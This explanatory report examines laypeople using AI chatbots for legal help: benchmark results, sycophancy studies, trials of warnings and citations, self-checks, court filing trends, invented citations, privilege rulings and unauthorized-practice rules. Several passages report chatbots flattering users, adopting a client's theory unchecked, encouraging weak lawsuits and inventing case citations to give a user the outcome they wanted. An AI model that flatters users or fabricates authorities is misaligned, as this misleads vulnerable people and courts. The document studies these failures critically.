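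In a dispute over performance pay, the client believed that the employer had underpaid wages. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts, and the conversation supported every claim in its memo. But it scored zero on the legal issues that decided the case. It had adopted the client's theory without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus. A client who checked the memo against the conversation would have found nothing wrong. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

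The results also depended on how the client behaved. The researchers ran each case with a simulated client who was cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or gave short, reluctant answers, while clients who challenged them got nearly as good a result as cooperative ones. Real clients are less consistent than simulated ones, but someone who is ashamed of a debt or afraid of a landlord may well behave like the withdrawn client and get worse advice as a result.

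A tenant came to the University of Sussex housing clinic with nine legal grounds for a claim against her landlord, which AI had clearly influenced. The problems she described were real and her argument was well organised, but only her claim for the deposit was feasible. In another case, a chatbot reportedly told an American woman that her lawyer had "gaslit" her.

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people made a range of decisions with help from a measurably sycophantic model. On average, they became more confident in their choices, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Another benefit was that different people's choices became more alike, but a more sycophantic version of the model weakened this effect. The paper warns that sycophancy could do more harm on subjects closer to people's identities. A divorce or a dismissal seems closer to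 a person's identity than an ordinary decision does, so the result may not carry over.

People who want comfort from a model may be at more risk of getting an unreliable answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes training models on answers rewritten to add reassurance and sound like a close friend, with instructions to leave every fact unchanged. These models were less accurate and more sycophantic. JUSTICE worries about this because some of its participants wanted legal help and emotional support in the same conversation. Asking about the law in a separate conversation, without discussing feelings, may be safer.

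### What warnings and links do

Chatbots carry short warnings. In August 2024, ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The borrower can't tell from this which information is important or how to check it.

The Princeton thesis tested whether such warnings work. It randomly assigned people to see a weak, medium or strong warning, a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, or no message. They then read a legal scenario, discussed it with a chatbot and rated the advice. None of the warnings clearly reduced trust, and the marketing claim didn't clearly increase it. The stronger warnings may have had a small effect, but the results were inconclusive.

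Links to sources are more useful than warnings because a reader can follow them, but they can also make a wrong answer look already checked. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on questions about skin conditions. The doctors saw a model's answers with the passages it cited, but didn't know that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. A borrower is less prepared to read a statute than these doctors were to read about skin conditions.

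### Whether people do better with a model

No published experiment seems to have measured whether people with real legal problems get better results with a chatbot than without one. The closest studies measure something else or involve people with training.

Models can make legal texts slightly easier to understand. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either an original text or a model's simplified version, then asked them multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised scores by 3.5 percentage points for legal texts and 14.6 points for medical research papers, so legal texts may be harder to simplify without losing something. *JudgmentLens* (2026) had sixteen people without legal training read court judgments with an AI tool and as ordinary PDFs, but that is too few people to detect a gain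 of a few points.

Most experiments on legal work have used law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. In a later trial, students did better work with AI on four of six tasks (Michigan Law, 2025). Law students can recognise some bad answers, so these results don't show how laypeople would do.

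The most informative experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food stamps and what applicants must report. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw chatbot suggestions, which the researchers had written in advance to control how many were wrong. The suggestions each caseworker saw were between 53% and 100% accurate.

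Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those whose chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate got 76%, and even a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate raised the score to 57%. But wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, especially on easy questions. They would usually have got these right on their own, but a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

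They also ignored a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still got only 65% right, compared with 22% for the control group. So they seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Laypeople would probably find this even harder. But the borrower could ask the chatbot questions and look things up, which the caseworkers couldn't do.

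*AI and Human Guidance in Labor Conciliation* (Seira, 2025) describes a trial in Mexico City that planned to enrol more than 4,000 dismissed workers who were about to meet their former employers for compulsory settlement talks. One group would get no extra information. The others would get a two-minute video, either alone, with information from law students, or with an AI tool. The trial would compare how many workers settled and for how much. It was due to end in February 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet. It should show whether an AI tool does as well as a law student, though the researchers set up the tool for this purpose and it is not an ordinary chatbot.

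### Checking an answer

Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting a tool's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing. The borrower should therefore choose checks that don't depend on legal judgement.

The first is to open each source the answer cites. The borrower should look for the rule on the legislature's or the court's website and check that it is a New York rule, that it is still in force, and that it matches the chatbot's answer. If the borrower can't find the rule, it may not exist. If the link leads to a collection agency's blog, the claim still needs checking.

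The second is to ask for the opposing case, preferably in a new conversation, because the old one already contains the borrower's view of the dispute. The borrower could write:

> I represent a company that bought a credit card debt and is suing the borrower in New York City. The borrower's planned defence is below. What are its weakest points, and what evidence would I need to defeat it?

Sycophancy now works in the borrower's favour, because it pushes the model to look for faults. The model might point out that the defence depends on the date of the last regular payment, which the borrower can check in old bank statements. If they show a payment in 2024, the claim may not be too old after all. It also helps to ask a different model the original question. Any disagreement shows the borrower what to check, though the models can also agree on a wrong answer because they learn from much of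 the same text.

Neither check is good at finding omissions. Williams argues that the only sure way to find them is to redo the work, which the borrower can't do. Checking the answer against an official list is a reasonable substitute. New York's tick-box form for answering a debt suit lists the common defences, so the borrower can compare it with the chatbot's list and ask about any the chatbot left out.

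Deadlines need a separate check, because someone who gets the date wrong can lose the case however good their defence is. The summons should give the time limit, and the court clerk can confirm it. Clerks generally can't advise on whether a defence will work, but they can give legal information such as deadlines. For an agency's decision, such as a refusal of benefits, the agency can give the deadline for an appeal.

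The borrower also shouldn't rely on a chatbot's answer alone before doing something that is hard to undo, such as signing a settlement, admitting the debt in writing or moving out of a flat. Missing a deadline can be just as final. If the borrower can't get help before November 30, it is usually better to file a simple answer with the court on time than to wait for a perfect one.

### When a lawyer's check is worth the fee

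The free checks reduce the risk but don't remove it. The next step is limited review, and whether it is worth paying for depends on how much it reduces the expected loss. If p is the chance that acting on the model's answer leads to a loss, q is the chance after a lawyer has checked it, L is the size of the loss and f is the fee, the check is worth buying when

(p − q) × L > f

Suppose a lawyer charges $350 to check the model's draft, a little less than Clio's average hourly rate for contract work, and the check cuts the chance of a loss from 8% to 2%. In the caterer's example, the chance is 8% with the model's draft and 2% with the lawyer's contract.

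| Amount at stake | Average loss avoided | Gain after the $350 fee | Check pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $90 | −$260 | 25.3% |
| $6,000 | $360 | +$10 | 7.8% |
| $20,000 | $1,200 | +$850 | 3.8% |

With $1,500 at stake, the lawyer's check costs almost four times what it saves, while with $20,000 at stake it is clearly worthwhile. The caterer and the cook, with $6,000 at stake, would gain $10 from the check, which makes a model's draft checked by a lawyer narrowly their best option. If the lawyer charged for a full hour at $384, they would do better without the check.

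The rule is hard to apply because a layperson seldom knows p. Error rates from published tests can't replace p, since many errors cause no loss.

The last column of the table gets around part of this problem. It shows how high p would have to be for the check to pay, assuming that q is 2%:

p > q + f ÷ L

For the borrower's $2,400 debt, p would have to be above about 17%. The borrower only needs to judge whether the risk is likely to be higher than one in six. It is probably lower for someone who has confirmed the deadline, read the statute and found the old bank statements, but it may well be higher for someone who has only a chatbot's "yes, probably".

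The borrower's own checks therefore reduce the value of paying for a review. If they cut p from 8% to 4% in the caterer's example, and q stayed at 2%, a $350 review would be worth its price only if more than $17,500 were at stake. If a legal aid clinic or a court's help centre will look at the answer for free, asking takes only time, so it is worth doing even for small sums.

L is the amount a mistake could cost, which may be much more than the price of the deal. The neighbours' garage brings in $1,200 a year, but a fire could destroy both the garage and the car stored in it. The rule is also based on averages, but a family that couldn't pay its rent after losing $6,000 has good reason to buy a check that only breaks even on average.

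The value of the check also depends on what the lawyer sees. A lawyer who reads only the chatbot's answer can correct its legal errors but won't know about an earlier judgment or a payment the borrower forgot to mention. If that left q at 5% instead of 2%, the review of a $6,000 matter would save $180 and no longer be worth $350. The borrower should send the summons, the complaint and a list of payment dates along with the answer.

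## Going to court with a chatbot's help

The borrower in Brooklyn has until November 30 to turn a chatbot's answer and a few checked facts into something the court will accept. A model can do much of the writing in a small lawsuit, but the borrower still has to deliver the papers, supply the evidence and speak to the judge. Judges read papers from people without lawyers generously but expect those people to follow the same rules as lawyers, according to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*.

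### From the complaint to the hearing

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes what happened and asks the court for something. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) explains that most state courts only require a complaint to tell the other side what the dispute is about. A federal complaint must also show why the case belongs in federal court and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. Filing it costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts. A model is good at putting a rambling account into date order and listing what the plaintiff has to prove. It can't supply facts the plaintiff forgot to mention, and it's a poor judge of whether the claim is worth bringing because it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

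The borrower is the defendant, so the first document they file is an answer. A chatbot can explain terms like "laches" on New York's tick-box form and suggest which facts support which defence. The form doesn't ask for court cases, so there is little risk of the chatbot inventing one. The borrower is more at risk of forgetting to raise the time limit as a defence.

Each side then has to serve its papers on the other, which means delivering them by a method the court accepts. In New York, the borrower can't mail the answer personally, because whoever serves papers must be an adult who isn't a party to the case. A chatbot may not mention this rule unless the borrower asks. The court clerk can confirm it.

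The next stage is motions, which ask the judge to decide something, usually in writing. A debt buyer might ask for summary judgment, which means winning without a trial because there is no real dispute about the important facts. To prevent this, the borrower needs evidence, such as bank statements that show no regular payment after May 2022 and a sworn statement about them. A model can draft the sworn statement, but the borrower has to swear to it and should delete anything they don't personally know. People also start citing court decisions at this stage, so there is a danger that they will cite cases the model invented.

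A model can help the borrower prepare for the hearing by playing a sceptical judge or by condensing the story into a one-page timeline. Using it in the courtroom is riskier. A federal judge caught a lawyer using a chatbot to answer questions during a hearing, and barred lawyers from doing this in her court (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). The ban applies to lawyers, but a borrower who wants to use a phone at the hearing should ask the clerk first.

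Many cases settle before a hearing. OregonLawHelp, a legal information site, has a sample chatbot prompt for a letter offering a debt collector half of the debt over two years. That could be a good offer for someone who clearly owes the money. But by sending the same letter, the borrower in Brooklyn would be offering $1,200 to end a claim that is probably too old to succeed.

### A tenant who won and a plaintiff who lost

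Justice in Aging's *Eviction Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that 3% to 10% of tenants have a lawyer in eviction cases, compared with 81% to 90% of landlords. Lynn White fell behind on payments for a mobile home in Long Beach, California, and lost her first case with a court-appointed lawyer. White then represented herself on appeal, according to Marcus's *The new public defender*. She used ChatGPT and Perplexity to look for mistakes in the judge's decisions, research case law and draft her replies. She got the eviction notice overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent.

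A model may be more useful in an appeal than in a trial, because an appeal court mostly reviews the earlier proceedings for legal errors. White could give the model written decisions to work on and didn't have to gather new evidence. Nobody knows whether she would have won without the model, and people who win with a chatbot's help are more likely to appear in the news than people who lose.

In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Ohio lawyer James Tyminski describes a woman who sued one of his firm's clients without a lawyer. She filed five or six very long amended complaints, which Tyminski thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her whole case. Although Tyminski was on the other side, he believed she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

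If Tyminski is right about the AI, the woman lost a reasonable claim partly because writing had become too easy. Someone who has to type every page is unlikely to write six long complaints. A model can also shorten a document, so she would have done better to ask it for the few facts that support the claim, on as few pages as possible.

### The increase in lawsuits without lawyers

Two large studies of American federal courts show that many more people now sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases since 2005. About 11% of cases from 2005 to 2022 involved a self-represented litigant, and the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only self-represented plaintiffs, in about 2.8 million cases since 2008. Their share rose from 11.33% before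 ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. Both studies leave out prisoners' lawsuits, which is probably why their figures are much lower than the 27% reported for 2000 to 2019.

Cohen-Sasson found that the share did not jump significantly when ChatGPT came out but began growing faster, by about 3 percentage points a year instead of 0.08, as one would expect if people took up a new tool gradually. In both studies, the number of cases filed by lawyers hardly changed, so there is no clear sign that people were dropping their lawyers.

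Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. Shah and Levy found that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. Cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. These figures don't show chatbots helping people like the borrower defend themselves, but most debt suits are in state courts, which the studies don't cover.

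Both studies also looked for signs of AI in the complaints. Shah and Levy ran 200 random complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. With a sample of 200, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so 18% is not the share of self-represented people who used AI, although some accounts of the study treat it that way. Shah and Levy think that share is probably higher.

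Cohen-Sasson's method is easier to inspect. It ranks each complaint on three features that are typical of AI-generated text: sentences of similar length, words that models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Suppose a complaint's sentences are more even than those of 80% of complaints, it uses more AI-typical words than 70%, and its vocabulary is more varied than that of 85%. Its score is

0.80 + 0.70 + 0.85 = 2.35

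and any complaint above 2.25 counts as AI-flagged. Some people have always written like this, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints from before ChatGPT that also passed the threshold. This left 13.9% of the later complaints that people had written freely, and 4.3% of those on court forms. The sample consisted of 12,842 self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory" cases.

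Most plaintiffs who filed flagged complaints seem to be new to court. Of the flagged complaints that didn't use a court form, 79.4% came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones. Flagged complaints had no clear link to poverty. Courts waived the filing fee in 27.3% of flagged cases and 24.4% of unflagged ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

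The share of all self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, but the number with waivers probably rose because there were many more of these plaintiffs. Applying these percentages to average quarterly filings gives about 1,760 waivers per quarter before ChatGPT and 2,310 after. More poor people seem to be suing, but the number of other plaintiffs grew faster.

### Whether AI caused the increase

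Shah and Levy find the increase hard to explain without AI, though they don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. They base this partly on where the increase occurred. It was concentrated in kinds of case that people often brought without lawyers even before ChatGPT, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent from patent and product liability cases. It was also spread across the country, with the 2025 figure higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022 in all but six states.

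Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations, including the economy. Americans' household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their debts can't pay lawyers either. Patent holders and shareholders tend to be wealthy, so hard times would also increase the number of simple cases but not complex ones. This is a good objection to the argument based on kinds of cases, and a national downturn would also affect nearly every state.

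But the response also points out that people who fall behind on debts get sued, so hardship would produce more self-represented defendants, but their numbers fell. Hardship could still lead more people to sue over a lost job or home.

Another explanation is that federal agencies stopped enforcing the law on people's behalf. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost 70% of its lawyers. This may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but it can't explain why the share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the administration that made these changes took office.

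The Georgetown response also questions the reliability of AI detectors. They can mistake the writing of people who learned English as a second language for a model's, and in one study paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Shah and Levy partly answer the first point, because Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. However, lawyers probably wrote most of those, so its error rate on complaints by people who write English as a second language is still unknown. If Pangram missed some AI-written complaints, the true share would be higher than 18%.

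A rough calculation suggests that obvious AI drafting doesn't account for the whole increase. In Cohen-Sasson's figures, self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after, so the extra cases make up about 35% of the later total. The 13.9% of complaints flagged as AI-written would explain about two-fifths of the extra cases, even if none of those plaintiffs would otherwise have sued. The rest could come from the causes in the Georgetown response, or from people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves, which a detector wouldn't flag.

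Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has been able to show whether AI leads to lawsuits that wouldn't otherwise exist. Individual cases suggest that it sometimes does. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached roughly 80 lawyers and organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, and found nobody to take the case. He and his son wrote the complaints with AI and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them.

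### Whether AI-written complaints do worse

Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented people's cases before and after ChatGPT's release. They included only cases that ended within 180 days. Many recent cases are still open, so without this limit the slow cases would be missing only from the later group.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
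| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The Georgetown response cites fewer losses and more settlements as signs of improvement. But a dismissed case also usually leaves the plaintiff with nothing. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76% of cases, so about three more cases in every hundred settled. Shah and Levy consider this broadly stable, and their data don't show how much the settlements were worth. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, so there were roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements.

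Cohen-Sasson compared complaints flagged for AI use with unflagged ones from the same period, leaving out court forms. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. More of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered (47.8%, compared with 39.0%). Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, but the first figure is based on only three wins in 47 cases.

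The studies seem to disagree, with one finding almost no change and the other finding that AI-flagged cases do worse. But both could be right. If about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only

0.14 × 7.5 ≈ 1 point

which is too small to see in Shah and Levy's averages. They measured the outcomes of everyone who went to court without a lawyer, including the majority with no visible AI text. Cohen-Sasson's comparison is closer to the effect of AI, but the people who used it may also have had weaker claims.

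Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the gap. Flagged complaints cited more law (about 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4), but federal judges look for specific facts that make the claim plausible, and a model can't include these unless the plaintiff supplies them. Writing a complaint also used to be hard enough to discourage people with weak claims. A lawyer might have warned them, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may encourage them. The data can't separate these explanations.

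So the 7.5 points don't show that using a chatbot harms a good claim. To find that out, researchers would have to give a chatbot to some people and not to others with similar claims, as in the Mexico City trial of dismissed workers. For now, the safest conclusion is that citations and polished prose don't make up for missing facts in a complaint.

### The burden on courts and opponents

Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the items in a court's record of a case, such as motions, replies and orders. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented people's cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. This figure combines two changes. The number of entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and the number of cases nearly doubled:

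1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58

Entries per case also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, when both sides had lawyers. This resembles the arms race that Curl and colleagues described, though so far cases take no longer to finish than before.

Opponents also pay more. Minh Vu, a lawyer who defends companies against disability discrimination claims, told Bloomberg Government that these cases are far more expensive when the plaintiff uses AI, because such plaintiffs don't worry about the cost or time of a fight (*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an insurer that has sued OpenAI over one woman's filings.

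The Georgetown response objects to calling these people a burden, since they are using the only help they can afford. It adds that filings by people with lawyers rose by nearly 8% between 2020 and 2025, and that debt collectors also use AI. Shah and Levy's figures partly support the response. Federal courts received about 31,170 more civil cases in 2025 than the average before ChatGPT, with 59% of the increase coming from people representing themselves and 41% from people with lawyers.

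The pressure may be greater in state courts, which handle over 90% of American lawsuits. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy said that more people can get into court but the queue may get longer. He suggested letting judges use AI for routine work but still make the decisions themselves. Cohen-Sasson opposes banning self-represented people from using AI and would rather train court staff and sort cases earlier.

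### Invented cases and penalties

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material a model made up, mostly invented citations. The list had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 entries from the United States in October, of which 885, or 59%, involved people representing themselves.

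Charlotin doesn't consider this a major problem, and the numbers are small compared with how many lawsuits are filed. Self-represented people filed about 100,000 federal cases in the 2023 to 2025 fiscal years alone, so 885 would be less than 1% even if all of them came from federal courts. But the database includes only the inventions that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many it misses.

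The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the latest figures may still rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin mostly attributes the fall to better models, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence against this explanation. Across eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o version from 2024. Perhaps more people now check their citations or use chatbots that search first.

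Lawyers often pay for these mistakes. In the 158 US entries where a lawyer's case led to a fine or an order to pay costs, Vaquill found a median amount of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. In several cases, judges wrote that they would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had admitted the mistake sooner.

Self-represented people seem to pay fines less often. Bloomberg Government knew of at least 24 who had paid one between mid-2023 and early 2026. But they can lose the case. One self-represented person's complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae cited two invented cases. In 2023, a Maine court dismissed the complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's legal fees and costs. Marcus describes a dispute between a family and a school board in which a self-represented defendant cited 42 authorities that didn't exist. The judge concluded that the program had invented them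 to reach the outcome the defendant had asked for.

Britain shows a similar pattern. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, 64% of them involving people without lawyers. Employment tribunals, where many people represent themselves, accounted for 24%. Lee, a barrister, warns that the figures describe only the cases collected and don't show which group makes more mistakes. Lawyers make them too, and *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a barrister who relied on an AI-invented ruling in a $21 million oil dispute. In Australia, a man named Nash appealed without a lawyer in 2023 and cited cases that didn't exist. The court suspected that he had used a program like ChatGPT, and dismissed the appeal because it had no merit.

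*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that people without lawyers often don't know that a model can invent cases, and lack access to the databases lawyers use to check citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for comparing a model's work with real court records. The borrower should delete any citation they can't find in those records, and tell the court at once if one has already reached the judge.

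### Telling the court about AI

Whether the borrower has to disclose a chatbot's help depends on the court and sometimes on the judge. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI use, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to disclosure requirements, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring people to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a document to vouch that its citations and quotations are real, however they produced it. This seems more useful than a disclosure rule, because knowing that someone used AI doesn't tell the judge whether the cited cases exist.

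The borrower can look for a rule on the court's website or ask the clerk. Even if the court has no rule, they are responsible for what they sign.

### Whether the other side can read the chats

Attorney–client privilege usually keeps conversations with a lawyer confidential. A separate protection, work product, covers material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two American courts reached different results on whether these rules protect chats with a model.

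In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a man accused of fraud had made with Claude. Attorney-client privilege didn't protect the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass on what users typed. The work-product rule didn't apply either, because the man's lawyers hadn't asked him to make the documents.

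In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a company asked to see how a woman suing it without a lawyer had used ChatGPT. A magistrate judge in Michigan refused the request because the work-product rule protects what people prepare for their own lawsuits. The judge found that she had not lost that protection by typing the material into ChatGPT, since that was not the same as showing it to an opponent.

The Michigan ruling fits the borrower better, since they have no lawyer and the case is civil. But neither decision binds a New York state court, and a judge there could rule differently, so it is safer not to tell a chatbot anything that would be harmful if the other side read it. That makes it risky to ask a model for the weakest points in the borrower's defence, which is one of the best checks on an answer, because the reply would be useful to the debt buyer. The borrower can reduce the risk by describing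 the defence in general terms, without names or admissions. Deleting the conversation later could make things worse, because people in a lawsuit generally have to keep relevant evidence.

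## Who may lawfully offer legal help by software

The borrower in Brooklyn can lawfully answer the lawsuit with a chatbot's help, because people may act for themselves in court. But a company that sells a tool for answering debt suits, or a neighbour who tells the borrower which boxes to tick, could be breaking the rules against the unauthorised practice of law (UPL).

### What the rules forbid

In most states, practising law includes appearing in court for someone else, giving them legal advice and helping them complete legal documents. New York's rule covers advice to a particular person about their own case, as the federal judge Kaplan explained in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (2026). In 1967 the state's highest court held that publishing a self-help book on estates, with sample forms and instructions for filling them in, was not the practice of law. So an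 unlicensed author may explain every defence to a debt suit in print, but may not tell a particular borrower which ones to use.

Kalish points out that the rules exempt people who act for themselves but not friends who help them. Many states also let real estate brokers do some legal paperwork, and federal agencies run fifteen programmes in which people who aren't lawyers help with claims. New York lets law students advise clients after two semesters if an approved legal aid organisation supervises them.

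Penalties for the unauthorized practice of law can be severe, but prosecutions are rare. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) lists prison terms of two to ten years in Texas, up to five in Florida and up to one in California. New York allows up to four years, but only when someone poses as a lawyer and causes real harm. Many disputes start because a lawyer reported someone, without any complaint from a customer. Private lawsuits may be a greater risk for companies, and can be brought by lawyers, bar associations and, in some states, customers.

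States once had much looser rules on who could practise law. According to Kalish, an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter the same right. Early restrictions dealt with unlicensed people who represented others in court. In the late 1800s, companies began to do legal paperwork and compete with lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers. Bar associations pushed for wider rules in those years, saying they wanted to protect the public.

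Licensing plainly benefited lawyers, but it also protects clients who can't judge the quality of legal work. Kaplan adds that licensing tests character, which matters because a dishonest adviser might hide a conflict of interest or encourage a client to mislead the court.

### Working out whether a tool is legal

A company that wants to sell a $20 tool to help borrowers answer debt suits should first ask whether the tool applies the law to one person's facts. A page that explains New York's three-year limit on such suits gives legal information, but a tool that asks for the date of the last payment and then recommends ticking the time-limit box gives legal advice. Even help with a form can count as practising law. In 2002 a New York court held that a paralegal had done so by using "independent judgment" to help a client fill one in.

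The company should then ask whether the tool prepares documents, since in most states preparing them can be illegal even without separate advice. Software that copies the borrower's name and address into a blank form does little more than a typist would, but if it chooses the defences or clauses, it is doing part of a lawyer's job.

Calling a product an "AI lawyer" is risky anywhere, and in Alaska the name could decide whether the company broke the law. An unlicensed person there violates the rule against unauthorized practice of law only by claiming to be a lawyer and also either representing someone in court or giving paid legal help. A company that sold legal advice in Alaska without claiming to be a lawyer would, at least in theory, be acting lawfully.

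The company also has to check the law of each state where it has customers. A New York law firm once could not collect its fees because it had served a California client without a California licence. Georgia forbids nonlawyers, including companies, to provide legal advice or services. California forbids unlicensed practice but has no statute that defines it, so a company has to work out the limits from court decisions. A website that serves the whole country therefore has to comply with the strictest state's law, block customers in some states or risk breaking the law there.

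### LegalZoom and the rules for forms

Long before chatbots, courts and legislatures had to decide when selling legal forms became giving legal advice. Missouri's highest court ruled in 1978 that companies could sell divorce kits as long as they gave buyers no personal advice. LegalZoom's service was harder to classify because its software filled in a template with customers' answers to questions on its website, and employees checked the result for spelling mistakes and inconsistent names before mailing it to the customer.

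Missouri customers of LegalZoom brought a class action to get their money back, and in *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011) a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claim. People who bought a divorce kit filled it in themselves, but LegalZoom's customers paid for a finished document. LegalZoom's staff had programmed its software to choose wording according to Missouri law, which the judge thought was much like a lawyer asking a client questions and then drafting a document. The parties settled before trial, so no court gave a final ruling, and LegalZoom kept selling documents.

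North Carolina produced a clearer rule after a dispute with LegalZoom. The state's definition of practising law covers any legal service for someone else, paid or unpaid, and the state bar pursued LegalZoom under it. LegalZoom responded with a federal antitrust complaint. The US Supreme Court had just ruled, in a case about North Carolina's dental board, that boards run by members of a profession can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them, which probably strengthened LegalZoom's position. The parties reached an agreement in 2015, and the legislature later wrote it into law.

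North Carolina law lets a website generate legal documents from a customer's answers if the provider meets certain conditions. Customers must be able to see the blank template or the finished document before they pay. A North Carolina lawyer must have reviewed each template, including every part that could appear in the result. The provider must handle complaints, register with the state bar each year for a small fee, and tell customers that the forms don't replace a lawyer. It can't limit its liability. The bar can't refuse a registration, so it can't use registration to keep competitors out.

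In the late 1990s, a federal court held that Parsons Technology had broken Texas's ban on the unauthorized practice of law by selling software with legal forms and instructions. While the company's appeal was pending, the legislature exempted software, according to the ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The exemption also covers books, forms and websites, provided that the product states clearly and conspicuously that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

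The $20 tool could therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another:

| State | Relevant rule | A tool that selects a borrower's defences |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Only lawyers may give legal advice or services | Probably illegal |
| New York | Only lawyers may advise a particular person on their case | Probably illegal |
| California | Only lawyers may practise law, which no statute defines | Unclear |
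| North Carolina | Document websites are exempt on conditions | Legal if a lawyer can review every template |
| Texas | Software is exempt if it carries a clear notice | Probably legal with the notice |
| Alaska | Nobody may claim to be a lawyer while providing legal help | Probably legal without that claim |

### Why chatbots strain the rules

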